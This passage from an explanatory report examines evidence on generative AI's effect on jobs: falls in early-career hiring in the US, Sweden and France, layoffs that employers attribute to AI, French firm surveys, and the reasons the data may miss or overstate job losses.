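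A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records that track employment by industry instead of occupation. The paper compared industries state by state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of early-career workers fell by 12 percent in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

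The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but it measures new hires relative to existing staff, so it can recover even if fewer people are getting jobs. A firm that hires 16 people a year for a junior staff of 80 has the same rate as one that hires 20 for a staff of 100.

Swedish researchers used records of the country's entire workforce up to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The fairest American comparison is an earlier estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that also allowed for changes at each firm. It was about twice as large, at 13 percent in July 2025. The Swedish researchers attributed a general fall in job advertisements mainly to the weak economy, but thought AI was partly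 responsible for young people's difficulties. Other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations where AI could do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the difference at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

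Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms. This resembles the accounting firm where fewer juniors leave. Some young people who did not get a permanent contract may also have found temporary work, so the 75,000 cannot be a count of people AI put out of work.

Some French headlines said that AI was already eliminating jobs or replacing workers. Rahmoune (2026) wrote in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) described remote workers as the first to be replaced by AI, but the figure in its summary was a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Reporters had drawn similarly unsupported conclusions from Suleyman's prediction.

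### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of the drop came from the federal and other governments, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts in 2025. Excluding governments, the total still fell by a little under a quarter, and employers' hiring plans rose by 36 percent.

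Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 2026 cuts, about a fifth of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the count. If all of these were white-collar jobs, they would be less than 0.5 percent of white-collar employment. Since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI separately, employers have blamed it for 214,218 cuts, about a seventh of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

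The monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas told The Hill that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". Inland News Today reprinted the article as *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

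Procter & Gamble may account for much of the November increase. It announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Product supply means making and shipping goods, so many of these jobs are probably in factories and warehouses. They have little to do with Suleyman's 18-month prediction, which was about people who work at computers, and the company may take until 2030 to cut them.

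Insurance is closer to what Suleyman had in mind. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most in any month on record, and 13,921 in the first 11 months of the year, more than double the total for the same period of 2025. Allstate, a large American insurer, was cutting staff as part of an AI efficiency program. The numbers are still small, but claims departments do a lot of the routine computer work that AI handles best.

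Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may welcome layoffs attributed to AI but worry if the cause is poor sales, and a company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. Other companies lay people off to free up money for AI. In those cases AI is a real cause of the layoffs, even though it has not automated the workers' tasks.

Other employers have reasons not to mention AI. Staff, unions and customers may object, as happened at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A company may call its layoffs a restructuring when AI was one of several causes, and one that leaves positions empty has nothing to announce. The count could therefore overstate the layoffs caused by AI and still miss most of AI's effect on employment.

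Claims that AI has taken over work are better when they specify which work. Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast say an employer's plan must name that work, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Outsiders can check a law firm's claim that it has stopped hiring document reviewers because software now reads the documents, but they can't check a general reference to efficiency.

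### What employers expect

Surveys can detect effects that layoff counts miss, because they also include firms that have not announced layoffs. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between late February and early April 2026, just after Suleyman's prediction. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Of the firms using it, 31 percent had already seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms surveyed.

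Thirty-eight percent of firms said a lack of uses for AI was the main thing preventing them from using it more. Some were probably builders and manufacturers with few office tasks to automate, and others may not have discovered what the newest models can do. In either case, these firms were far from handing most of their office work to AI.

The managers surveyed expected larger productivity gains and modest job losses over the next three years, which is twice the 18 months Suleyman allowed for automating tasks. Managers are not especially good at predicting their own staffing, as Klarna's return to hiring human support agents shows, so the actual losses could be larger or smaller.

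Genre and Parpais also found that firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. Without lower prices, automation creates little of the extra demand that could save jobs in the worked example on accountants. Competition may eventually force prices down, but if the firms are right, payrolls will fall first.

### Job losses the data could miss

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI. The ADP data end in June 2026, four months after Suleyman's prediction, and the Swedish data end a year earlier, so neither can show any effect of the more capable models that came out in the autumn.

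ADP's sample covers full-time employees, so it would not show a freelance copywriter losing her clients or a company reducing its outsourcing abroad. It includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. It would also miss a new business that starts with three people and AI agents instead of the ten it once would have needed.

Headcounts also don't measure hours worked, so Suleyman's claim about tasks could be partly true in thousands of offices without any change in employment. Junior hiring could recover when the economy improves, even as AI takes over more tasks.

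Employment may also lag behind what AI can do. A law firm that recruits graduates once a year, many months before they start, will take a long time to reduce its junior staff, even if AI can already do much of their work. By August 2027, such a firm might have changed its recruitment plans but still employ nearly everyone it employs today.
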